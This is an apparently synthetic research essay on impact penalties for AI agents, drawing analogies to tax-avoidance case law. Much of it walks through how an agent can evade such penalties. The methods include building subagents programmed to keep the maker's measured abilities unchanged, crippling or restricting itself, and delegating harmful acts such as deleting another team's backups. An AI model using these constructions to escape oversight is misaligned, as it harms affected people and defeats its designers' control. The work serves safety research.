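# Designing side-effect penalties that resist evasion through subagents and offsetting

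## How side-effect penalties and tax rules are avoided

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact penalty or impact regularizer, lowers an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Designers can usually say what an agent should achieve but cannot list everything it should leave alone, and the penalty addresses this problem. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the standard example in an interview with the podcast AXRP. An agent has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. If it takes the direct path and breaks the vase, the breakage is a side effect, because the agent could have walked around the vase.

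A side-effect penalty works like a tax on impact, and it has a weakness in common with income tax. Both are based on a measured quantity, so an agent or taxpayer can reduce the charge as much by lowering the measurement as by lowering the actual impact or income. Taxpayers and their advisers have exploited this for about a century, and courts, legislatures and tax authorities have developed many rules in response.

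### The penalty formula

The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy specifies which action to take in each state, or how likely each action should be. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The available actions usually include a no-op, in which the agent does nothing for one step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define a no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

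*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward that a designer would ideally write into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. An ordinary reward leaves out the environment part, which would have to cover everything else the agent might disturb. But people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes of any kind can roughly stand in for the missing part.

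Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein started this line of work with *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), which Armstrong announced in May of that year as a write-up of earlier ideas about reduced impact. Krakovna credits them with the comparison on which most later proposals rest: set the world as it is beside the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing, and charge for the difference. Their treatment was abstract. Krakovna and colleagues gave the penalty separate parts that designers can choose one at a time. At every step the agent receives

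$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t*. The baseline *s′* is the state of the world with which the designers compare the actual state. The deviation measure *d* expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight *β* is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of deviation.

Designers could instead forbid certain changes outright, but Krakovna and colleagues think this is too rigid for a general rule. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would stop it. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the time saved by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. These outcomes depend heavily on the penalty's weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*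 (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs, and derives guarantees on how often violations occur.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. This works when the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it penalizes the agent for what other people do. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish. The empty plate would count as a departure from the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

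The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent is not penalized for it. Armstrong and Levinstein used a slightly different baseline, a world in which nobody ever deployed the agent. Later authors assume that the agent is present and always picks the no-op. Lindner and colleagues note that these two worlds can differ, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. An experiment with a vase on a conveyor belt also showed that, under the inaction baseline, the agent can gain by undoing its own useful work.

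*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. This baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action. After the agent pushes a box aside, the baseline for every later step includes the moved box, so the agent is penalized for the push once and cannot recover the penalty. However, comparing only the current state with the baseline would miss delayed effects. When an agent sets a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, one starting from the agent's action and the other from a no-op in its place. In both, the agent does nothing afterwards.

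All three baselines were easy to write down for small simulated grid worlds. The two that rely on inaction also assume that doing nothing is well defined and safe. Krakovna told AXRP that it is not so well defined in the real world, and Lindner and colleagues point out that it can be unsafe, since an agent that does nothing while driving a car on a highway will probably crash.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

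The deviation measure has to say how far apart the two states are. One early approach asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible act then drew the maximum charge, whether the agent had broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at how many states have become harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

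*S* is the set of all states, and |*S*| is their number. *R*(*x*; *y*) is how reachable state *y* is from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, less if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four states. Ignoring travel time, the agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. After it breaks one, it has lost access to two of the four, so the measure is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it has lost access to three, and the measure is 0.75. Only losses count, because the formula replaces any gain in reachability with zero.

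Turner and colleagues put goals in the place of states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary goals, which are not the agent's task, and charges the agent for any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The symbol ∅ is the no-op. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the future reward on auxiliary goal *i* that the agent could collect, with later rewards discounted, if it took action *a* now and then did its best at that goal. The comparison is with a no-op in the same state, so the formula already contains the stepwise inaction baseline. Auxiliary rewards come in arbitrary units, and Turner and colleagues remove them by dividing the penalty by a scale, the total that the agent could still earn on all the auxiliary goals after a no-op. With *P* for the penalty, *C* for the scale and *r* for the task reward,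 the agent receives

$$r - \lambda \cdot \frac{P}{C}$$

Suppose the auxiliary goals are keeping the vases on show and keeping the floor clear, and the agent could earn 10 on each after a no-op. If it breaks a vase and could then earn only 4 on the vases and 9 on the floor, the penalty is 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing this by the scale of 20 gives 0.35, so the agent loses 0.35 times *λ*, which is AUP's weight.

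AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch can do better at many goals than an agent that somebody is about to shut down. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for avoiding correction in this way, so Turner and colleagues chose the absolute difference.

### Tax avoidance and Gregory v. Helvering

Lawyers distinguish evasion, mitigation and avoidance as ways of paying less tax. Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance*, describe evasion as dishonest reporting, as when a cash business understates its takings. Mitigation is a saving that the statute clearly encourages or permits, such as a deduction for a gift to charity. In avoidance, which lies somewhere between the two, the taxpayer contrives transactions, often artificial ones, to escape a tax that the policy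 of the provision seems to require. Prebble and Prebble offer this only as a description, because the terms are controversial and some people deny that there is a meaningful line between avoidance and mitigation.

The classic American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage Corporation, for which she had paid $350,000. United held, among other assets, 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities Corporation. According to Polito (2014), in the article *Helvering v. Gregory*, United had bought them in 1922 for $10,413.07. By 1928 they were worth $133,333.33, and Gregory wanted to sell them and have the profit herself. The direct way would have drawn tax twice. United would have sold the shares and paid tax on its gain, and Gregory would then have paid a surtax on the dividend that brought her the money. She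 took a longer way:

1. On September 18, 1928, she had a new company, the Averill Corporation, organized in Delaware.
2. Two or three days later (the court records differ) United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On September 24 Averill dissolved and distributed its only asset, the Monitor shares, to Gregory.
4. She sold them the same day for $133,333.33.

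Averill did no other business, and nobody had intended it to do any.

Each step followed the Revenue Act of 1928. The Act let a shareholder receive stock tax-free if a company distributed it under a plan of reorganization. A reorganization could be a transfer of part of a corporation's assets to another corporation, if the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's only stockholder, controlled Averill. She therefore reported no gain on receiving the Averill shares. When Averill dissolved, she treated the Monitor shares as payment for her Averill stock and owed tax only on the gain. She counted $57,325.45, a proportionate part of what she had paid for United, as the cost of that stock, which left a gain of $76,007.88. About two thirds of the gain qualified for the lower capital-gains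 rate, and on her reading United owed nothing.

The Commissioner of Internal Revenue disregarded Averill, treated the whole $133,333.33 as a dividend and demanded another $10,678.16 in tax. Nobody disputed the facts, and the Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory. In *Gregory v. Commissioner*, Sternhagen (1932) reasoned that Averill was a complete corporation however short its life, and that such a detailed statute should be read literally. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1934) reversed the Board in *Helvering v. Gregory*. He agreed that anyone may arrange his affairs to keep his taxes low, writing that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", and he did not treat Averill as if it had never existed. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes", and that Congress had exempted reorganizations so that businesses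 could rearrange their holdings for business reasons, which did not include avoiding a shareholder's taxes.

The Supreme Court affirmed. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, accepted that a taxpayer may lawfully reduce or avoid taxes, and he set aside Gregory's motive. He asked whether what had actually happened was what Congress meant by a reorganization. He found that no business had been reorganized and that the transaction was "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization". Averill's only function had been to transfer shares to Gregory.

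Readers have often understood the case differently. In the traditional account, which Layser (2023) summarizes in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, the Court rejected the plan because of her motives. Whichever reading is right, the decision gave rise to several related doctrines, including business purpose, step transaction, substance over form and economic substance. Later, in *Higgins v. Smith* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court took *Gregory* to support the broad conclusion that courts should disregard transactions that change neither control nor the flow of economic benefits.

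Some scholars doubt that Gregory abused the reorganization rules. David Elkins, whose argument Layser reviews, points out that those rules only let her divide her company, United, in two. Her tax saving came from the rules on liquidations and capital gains, and nobody then considered it abusive to use those. If United had owned only Monitor shares, she could have liquidated it without dividing it first. Polito objects that Hand took double taxation of corporate profits as the norm and invented a business-purpose test to protect it, although the statute was a compromise among several views of sound taxation. *The Duke and the Lady* (Likhovski 2004) examines the politics of the case, which Hand decided soon after scandals over tax avoidance by leading bankers and industrialists, most prominently Andrew Mellon, a former Secretary of the Treasury.

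Elkins and Polito in effect disagree about a baseline. The tax Gregory avoided is the difference between what she paid and what she would have paid by another route, so it shrinks or disappears depending on which route counts as normal. Designers face the same decision when they choose the baseline *s′* for a side-effect penalty, usually with less guidance.

### The shared problem and a running example

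Gregory ended up with the proceeds of the Monitor shares, just as she would have after a sale and a dividend. Going through Averill changed only the legal category of the money she received. Tax law and side-effect penalties share this problem, because a party facing a charge on a measured quantity can change the measurement without changing the thing being measured.

A British case that Prebble and Prebble retell shows it with simple arithmetic, but had the opposite outcome. A tax on land sales applied only if the development value in a sale exceeded £50,000. The Bowater group planned to sell land to a company called Milton Pipes for more than £250,000. Bowater first sold a one-fifth share to each of five sister companies for £36,000, and each of them sold its share to Milton Pipes for £52,000. Each sister company made £16,000, far below the threshold, although together they made £80,000.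 In 1988 the House of Lords treated the sales as genuine, and Bowater escaped the tax. Legislators cannot foresee every such scheme, so many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule, a broad standard for arrangements that no specific rule covers.

Language models can also search for loopholes in rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests them on historical rule sets and on invented ones that each contain one planted loophole. Discovery levelled off much earlier in the invented sets than in the historical ones, once the models had found the planted loophole.

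A small example shows the same problem with a side-effect penalty. An agent has to free disk space on a company's server. The quick route is to delete another team's backups, and the careful route is to clear temporary files, which frees less space. With a weight of 1, the scores are as follows:

| Route | Task reward | Measured impact | Score without penalty | Score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
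| Quick: delete another team's backups | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Careful: clear temporary files | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty stops the agent from deleting the backups, because the careful route now scores 5 and deletion scores 2. The careful route wins at any weight between 4/7 (about 0.57) and 6. The two routes tie at the lower limit, where 10 − 8*β* = 6 − *β*, and above the upper limit even the careful route scores less than doing nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent begins to do useful work. In this example, the agent would take the careful route first.

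Harm to absent colleagues is a current concern with agents built on language models, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly examined these agents' side effects at evaluation time. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied a penalty to agents that grant each other favours at the expense of an absent team. In cases designed as traps, the penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the agents also granted somewhat fewer favours.

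The 8 in the table, however, is a measured impact, which the agent may be able to lower while still deleting the backups. At a weight of 1, it needs to hide only a little more than 3 of the 8 units to bring the measurement below 5, and the quick route then scores above 5 and wins. A heavier weight forces the agent to hide more, because the quick route beats the careful one only when its measured impact is below 1 + 4/*β*, which is 5 at a weight of 1 and 2 at a weight of 4. But once the measured impact of the quick route is as low as that of the careful one, no weight will make the agent prefer the careful route, even though the other team still loses its backups.

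In tax terms, an agent that takes the careful route is practising mitigation, because it lowers its penalty by doing less damage. An agent that falsifies the server's logs is committing evasion. Avoidance is harder for a designer to deal with, because the logs are accurate and the formula runs as written, but the penalty is still low. An agent can avoid the penalty by delegating, by offsetting, or by exploiting gaps in the measure. Armstrong discusses delegation in a 2020 essay on subagents, which the review *Low impact agency* (2023) cites.

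## How an agent escapes a penalty by building another agent

A subagent is a system that an agent builds, starts or instructs, and that then acts on its own. Agents built on language models now routinely start subagents. Willison (2025) describes how the coding tool Claude Code gives a goal to a separate agent, which starts with a fresh context and reports back when it has finished. A user can trigger this just by asking.

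Delegation matters because many side-effect penalties refer to one particular agent. AUP and relative reachability both measure only what that agent could do, much as the tax in the Bowater case applied to each sister company's gain separately. Armstrong explored the consequences in a series of essays in early 2020, which he combined in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). He argues that an agent (the maker) can often build a subagent that does what the penalty should prevent, while the maker's own penalty stays at or near zero. How well this works depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty is for gaining abilities or losing them.

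### Building a subagent without a penalty

When an agent's last action was a no-op, the actual state is identical to the stepwise inaction baseline, at least in a world without randomness, so any deviation measure gives zero. An agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing forever can therefore be penalized only for building it, whatever the subagent does.

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) illustrates this with a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns a task reward of 1 for reaching a blue button at the far end. Every three squares along one wall, an alcove contains a teleporter. A robot that steps on a teleporter can jump anywhere from then on, which in this example represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer gives AUP a single auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

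Suppose the red button is worth 100 and each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor *γ* of 0.9. A robot *k* turns from a teleporter could earn 100*γ*^(*k*+1), since it needs *k* turns to get there and one more to jump. The robot starts two turns away, so its measured ability is 72.9. A step closer would raise this to 81, for a penalty of 8.1, and a step back would lower it to 65.6, for a penalty of 7.3. Both penalties are far larger than the task reward. The penalty therefore works as intended, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two turns from the nearest teleporter.

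Suppose the robot has enough spare parts beside it to build a second robot, a subagent. While the first robot, the maker, builds the subagent, it stays two turns from a teleporter, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter itself. Its ability therefore remains 72.9, and building incurs no penalty. The maker then does nothing forever. The subagent walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button, and the maker collects the task reward, which is given when either robot is on the button. Armstrong adds that if the rules required the maker itself to be on the button, the subagent could cripple it and carry it there.

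In this example the subagent happens not to help the maker reach the red button. In general, a useful assistant would increase what the maker could achieve, and AUP would charge for the increase. Armstrong's answer is to choose the subagent's program so that this never shows up in the formula. The maker gives the subagent this program:

1. On the first turn, check whether the maker has started to pursue one of the auxiliary goals.
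2. If it has, dismantle yourself.
3. If it has not, do whatever the maker designed you to do.

To calculate *Q*ᵢ for the act of building, AUP's formula assumes that the maker pursues auxiliary goal *i* from the next turn on. On that assumption the subagent dismantles itself and leaves the world as it was, so

$$Q_i(s, \text{build}) = Q_i(s, \varnothing)$$

for every auxiliary goal, and the penalty is zero. In reality the maker never pursues goal *i*, and the subagent never dismantles itself. The construction needs one more condition. If the maker leaves the subagent running, the subagent must not do better on any auxiliary goal than the maker could have done alone. Otherwise the maker's best way to pursue that goal would be to leave it running, and its measured ability would go up. Armstrong notes that the subagent need not actually dismantle itself, as long as it helps or hinders the maker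 by just enough to keep the two values equal.

One reader objected that this construction implicitly expands the maker's set of actions, because the maker can now send requests to the subagent and give it programs that depend on past events as well as the present state. Armstrong agreed that this was worth stating, though he thought it already followed from the robot's ability to manipulate anything in the eight squares around it. Another reader doubted that the subagent could see what the maker was trying to do, since formal models of agents usually keep an agent's reasoning separate from its environment. Armstrong replied that the subagent doesn't need to know anything, because in a gridworld its program can make it move out of the way if the maker starts moving.

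Armstrong considers the assembly the part of his argument most open to criticism, because a half-built subagent that the maker could still reprogram might count as an increase in the maker's abilities. The maker should therefore design the program first, hardwire it early, and attach the legs last. Armstrong does not prove that this is always possible. He argues that nobody has proved it impossible, so a very intelligent agent should manage it in most situations.

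### Delegation on the company server

The agent that has to free disk space can use the same method. It builds a subagent, a small program that deletes the other team's backups but stops if the agent begins to work on an auxiliary goal. Building the subagent takes 1 unit of time and computing. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent's measured impact is 0.

| Route | Task reward | Cost of building | Maker's measured impact | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 4 |
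|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick: delete the backups | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −22 |
| Careful: clear temporary files | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Delegate: start a subagent that deletes the backups | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Delegation scores 9 at every weight. It is the best route when the weight is above 1/8; below that, the agent deletes the backups itself. A heavier penalty only makes delegation more attractive, because it lowers the score of the careful route. The adjustable weight in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* likewise cannot help while the measured impact is zero. But that method also replaces AUP's *Q*-values with arbitrary scoring functions, and a function that scored the state of the server rather than the agent's abilities would register the missing backups.

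The maker can gain from delegating even if building the subagent has some measured impact. At a weight of 1, delegation beats the careful route as long as that impact is below 4. Armstrong makes the general point that designers want the agent to do something and nearly everything useful draws some penalty, so building the subagent only has to draw a smaller penalty than the alternatives.

### Forecasts of what the subagent will do

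Krakovna and colleagues added no-op forecasts, also called inaction rollouts, to catch delayed effects, which include whatever a subagent does after it is built. A reader of Armstrong's essay *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) objected that he had left these forecasts out. A forecast that begins when the maker starts the subagent should include what the subagent then does. On this view, the maker can avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and the designer can choose goals that any subagent would achieve. One such goal could reward every state except the one that existed before the maker built anything.

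Armstrong replied that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks may be impossible. The reader's argument seems stronger here, because the example only requires the designer to recognize the starting state. Armstrong's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that the penalty for building a subagent must be larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the task. A subagent can control the measured quantities much more finely than ordinary actions can, so building one may be the useful action with the lowest penalty.

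The reader agreed that this comparison was necessary and pointed out another reason to delegate. On a winding road, a stepwise baseline with forecasts penalizes a self-driving car each time it turns the wheel, because the car crashes in the no-op forecast. An inaction baseline does not penalize those turns. An agent that starts a subagent and then does nothing has in effect switched from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline.

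Armstrong accepts that, with no-op forecasts, building a subagent turns the stepwise inaction baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the subagent is built. If the designer's forecasts assume any policy other than doing nothing, the maker escapes more easily. The maker programs the subagent to preserve the maker's abilities for as long as the maker follows that policy. The maker then does nothing, so the subagent can tell that it is not in the forecast, and the restriction no longer applies. Armstrong corrected the first version of this argument after a reader called Gurkenglas found a flaw in it. No-op forecasts therefore prevent the easiest escape, and what remains depends on the inaction baseline.

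### Gains and losses under the inaction baseline

Armstrong uses a second gridworld for this baseline. The auxiliary goal is again a red button, now worth 1, and any robot can walk to it. The maker starts eight turns away, so its ability is *γ*⁸, or 0.430 with the same discount factor. Nothing in this world changes unless the maker acts, so the baseline stays at 0.430 throughout. Suppose first that the designer penalizes only gains in ability. At a distance of *d* turns from the red button, the maker then pays

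$$\max(\gamma^{d} - \gamma^{8},\ 0)$$

times the weight of the penalty.

Two routes lead to the blue button. The short one takes 9 turns but passes right beside the red button, where the maker's ability would be 0.9 and the penalty for that turn would be 0.470. The long one takes 28 turns and stays at least eight squares away from the red button. If the weight is high, the maker takes the long route and earns *γ*²⁸, which is only 0.052. A subagent can take the short route. If the maker needs five turns to build it, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth 0.229. Delegation earns more reward than the long route whenever building takes fewer than 19 turns.

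The subagent also passes beside the red button and could press it on the next turn. But there is no penalty, because the formula measures the maker's ability to press the button, and the maker is still eight turns away. Armstrong also considers a version in which every route to the blue button incurs a penalty for the maker. In that version, building a subagent can give a strictly lower penalty than any other way of pressing the blue button, so the penalty gives the maker an incentive to delegate.

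The maker has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed a command to "go south", the maker could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its measured ability would jump to 0.9. The subagent also must not press the red button. If its route ran over the button, the maker could earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and its measured ability would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached. This restriction is weaker than the one on the maker, which must not even be *able* to press the button quickly. In the corridor with the teleporters, the subagent can therefore gain the ability to teleport, provided that it never lands on the red button.

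Penalties for lost ability work much better. In another version, the maker starts 15 turns from the red button, with an ability of 0.206, and must give its own legs to the subagent. If the subagent then acts independently, the maker can no longer reach the red button, so its ability falls to zero and it is penalized for the loss. Having the subagent press the button for the maker does not help, because the button works only once and the maker's ability is zero from then on. The maker can still use an obedient subagent, since it could always order the subagent to the red button, but this preserves the ability that the penalty protects.

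### The excess power of the maker and the pair

Armstrong shows that the difference between gains and losses is general. Let *V*ᵢ(*s*′) be the most that the maker could earn on auxiliary goal *i* from the baseline state *s*′. Let *v*ᵢ(*s*; *π*, *ρ*) be what goal *i* yields from the actual state *s* if the maker follows policy *π* and the subagent follows policy *ρ*. The maker has programmed the subagent to respond to each policy *π* with a particular policy *σ*(*π*). The maker's excess power is how far it could raise goal *i* above the baseline, given that program:

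$$P_i^{\text{maker}} = \max_{\pi}\, v_i\big(s;\, \pi, \sigma(\pi)\big) - V_i(s')$$

The excess power of the pair is how far the two could raise goal *i* if both were trying to:

$$P_i^{\text{pair}} = \max_{\pi,\,\rho}\, v_i\big(s;\, \pi, \rho\big) - V_i(s')$$

The pair can choose any combination that was open to the maker, and others besides. Its excess power is therefore never smaller:

$$P_i^{\text{pair}} \ge P_i^{\text{maker}}$$

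A penalty takes some function *f* of the excess power for each goal and sums it across all the goals. Designers want to apply the penalty to the agent and the subagent it builds together, but the formula applies it only to the agent that does the building.

If the penalty is for losses, *f*(*P*) = max(−*P*, 0), which never increases as *P* grows. The pair's penalty is then at most equal to the maker's, so a limit on the maker's penalty also limits the pair's. For example, if the baseline ability is 10, the maker's ability has fallen to 4, and the two together could reach 7, then the maker's loss is 6 and the pair's is 3.

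If the penalty applies only to gains, *f*(*P*) = max(*P*, 0), the inequality is reversed. The maker's ability may still be 10, giving a penalty of zero, while the pair could reach 1,000. The only remaining limit is on what the pair actually does on the auxiliary goals, not on what it could do. Whatever policy the maker follows, the result on goal *i* cannot exceed the baseline by more than the maker's excess power, because that power is a maximum over all the maker's policies.

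AUP uses the absolute value of the change, which is the sum of the gain and loss penalties, so the agent and its subagent must avoid both. In one method Armstrong describes, the subagent cripples the agent so that it can only do nothing or ask for more of some auxiliary goal. If asked, the subagent would raise that goal to the baseline level and no further. The agent never asks, but because it could, its measured ability equals the baseline and the penalty is zero, however powerful the subagent has become. Armstrong compares this to a person who spends or drops cash to keep the amount in their pocket low, but still has a bank card.

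Flo, who summarized the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that an agent could escape the penalty so easily. A subagent that will weaken its maker reduces what the maker can achieve, so building it should incur a large penalty unless the weakening is reversible. Armstrong argues that the subagent shares the maker's goal, including a penalty term that still refers to the maker, so it has reason to keep that term low and can strengthen or weaken the maker as necessary. Flo's objection holds for a subagent that only disables its maker, as the example with the legs shows, but it fails if the subagent can restore the maker's options on request.

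### Which measures survive

Armstrong also considers a measure that refers to no particular agent, which he and Levinstein called "twenty billion questions" in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. The designer picks millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities of these facts differ between a world with the AI switched on and one in which it never was, regardless of who causes the change.

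| Measure | What it penalizes | Could the agent build the subagent? | Does this neutralize the penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Losing access to states | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Any change in ability on the auxiliary goals | Probably | Yes | Mostly |
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in a very large set of facts | Yes | Yes | No |

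If a designer adds no-op forecasts to the stepwise inaction baseline, the last column applies from the moment the maker builds the subagent. In the company server example, suppose all 8 units of measured impact are lost options, because nobody can restore the deleted backups. The maker has lost those options too, no matter which agent deleted the backups, so its penalty includes the 8 units again. At a weight of 1, delegation then scores 10 − 1 − 8 = 1, so the agent takes the careful route instead.

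Armstrong thinks that subagents undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. AUP's designers wanted to keep the agent from gaining power, and subagents mostly defeat that limit. He says it would have been better to keep the limit on gains and lose the limit on losses. *Low impact agency* is more pessimistic about relative reachability. A subagent does not break that measure directly, but it lets the agent gain power, and a powerful enough agent can make large changes while keeping every state within reach. The paper also notes that the agent need not build anything, since it could persuade a human to do the work.

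Armstrong expects that the rich set of variables in twenty billion questions would probably stop the agent from doing anything. He and Levinstein also warned that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it liked. They meant the measure to catch an AI before it got that far.

### Agents that restrict themselves

In Armstrong's extreme version of this construction, the subagent encloses its maker. The maker never gives an order, and the subagent is programmed to obey orders only in circumstances that will never arise, so it is in effect the maker with fewer restrictions. In 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered the argument that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future copies had low impact too, but they did not find it fully reassuring. A penalty that refers to one agent does not give that agent such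 a commitment. Researchers have a similar concern about corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that a corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable agent that is not corrigible.

If the subagent is only the original agent with different restrictions, the original agent may not need to build a separate subagent. Armstrong concludes that the basic flaw is defining a penalty by what the agent could do in future, because the agent can lower such a penalty by restricting its own future actions.

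Another of his gridworlds shows this with a single robot and the stepwise inaction baseline. The robot's goal is to reach a blue button. It starts 7 turns from a red button, which is the auxiliary goal. The short route to the blue button takes 8 turns and passes within three squares of the red one. The long route takes 46 turns and leads up to 30 squares away from the red button. The robot can also disable its own ability to move south, toward the red button. Suppose it disables this ability for 31 turns, the blue button is worth 2 and the red one 1, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

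| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.861 | 0.501 | 0.360 |
| Long route | 0.016 | 0.872 | −0.856 |
| Disable moving south, then take the short route | 0.861 | 0.450 | 0.410 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the short route, the robot incurs a penalty when its ability to reach the red button rises and another when that ability falls. If it first disables moving south, it incurs only one penalty, for the drop from *γ*⁷ to *γ*³⁴. After that, walking past the red button no longer changes how soon it could get there. The robot was not going to move south anyway, so it loses nothing it would have used. Armstrong finds that the same trick works with the starting-state and inaction baselines.

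He traces the problem to the maximum in the formula. AUP and relative reachability both depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can gain by changing which actions are available. A penalty that depends only on the states of the world gives the agent no reason to do this. This protects less than it seems to, because a designer can also describe a robot that cannot go south as a robot in a different state. The agent's set of actions then formally never changes, but the robot behaves exactly as before.

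Self-restriction is not always bad. One reader pointed out that an agent may lower its penalty by gaining power only in a narrow, specialized way, which is often what designers want. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive. He later revised AUP's equations to rule out some of these tricks.

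## Charging an agent for what its subagents do

An agent gains from delegating only while the penalty formula treats its subagent as somebody else. Tax law has met the same move with attribution rules, under which the authorities count income that one person receives as the income of another, who then owes the tax. A designer could copy them by adding to the maker's penalty the measured impact of every agent in a chosen set *A*:

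$$\text{Penalty} = d_{\text{maker}} + \sum_{j \in A} d_j$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the measured impact of agent *j*. Putting the backup-deleting subagent in *A* adds its 8 units to the maker's penalty. At a weight of 1, this cuts the score for delegation from 9 to 1, below the careful route's 5. Delegation also becomes worse than deleting the backups directly, whatever the weight, because the maker still loses 1 by building the subagent and no longer avoids any penalty.

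The charge then depends on who belongs in *A*. Tax law has tried tests based on who earned the income, who controls the recipient, who owns the recipient and who benefits.

### Earnings, gifts and companies

In 1901 Guy Earl, a Californian lawyer, agreed with his wife that they would jointly own everything either of them earned. Federal tax rates rise with income, so splitting his pay between two tax returns would have lowered the total tax. In *Lucas v. Earl* (1930) the US Supreme Court ruled that he owed tax on all of his pay, because he had done the work. Justice Holmes accepted that the contract was valid, but held that the fruits, meaning Earl's salary and fees, could not be "attributed to a different tree from that on which they grew". The Court ruled this way even though Earl can hardly have meant to avoid the tax, since he signed the contract twelve years before the modern federal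 income tax existed.

*Helvering v. Horst* (1940) extended the idea to property. A father owned bonds with detachable coupons that each entitled the holder to an interest payment. Shortly before the payments were due, he cut off the coupons and gave them to his son, who collected the money. The Court held that the father owed the tax, because the power to dispose of income is equivalent to owning it and he had enjoyed the income by directing it to his son. If he had given away the bonds themselves, the son would have owed the tax on later interest.

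Courts are more willing to treat a company as separate from its owner for tax purposes. Uly Thompson, a Florida landowner, set up Moline Properties in 1928 because his mortgage lender wanted the land in a separate company as security. He later paid off the loan and regained full control. The company kept no books and had no bank account, and when it sold the land, Thompson wanted to report the gains as his own. In *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that a company is a separate taxpayer if its purpose amounts to business activity or if it actually does business, and Moline had taken over the mortgages and rented out a parking lot. Six years later, in *National Carbide v. Commissioner*, the Court added that complete ownership and control do not by themselves turn a subsidiary's income into its parent's.

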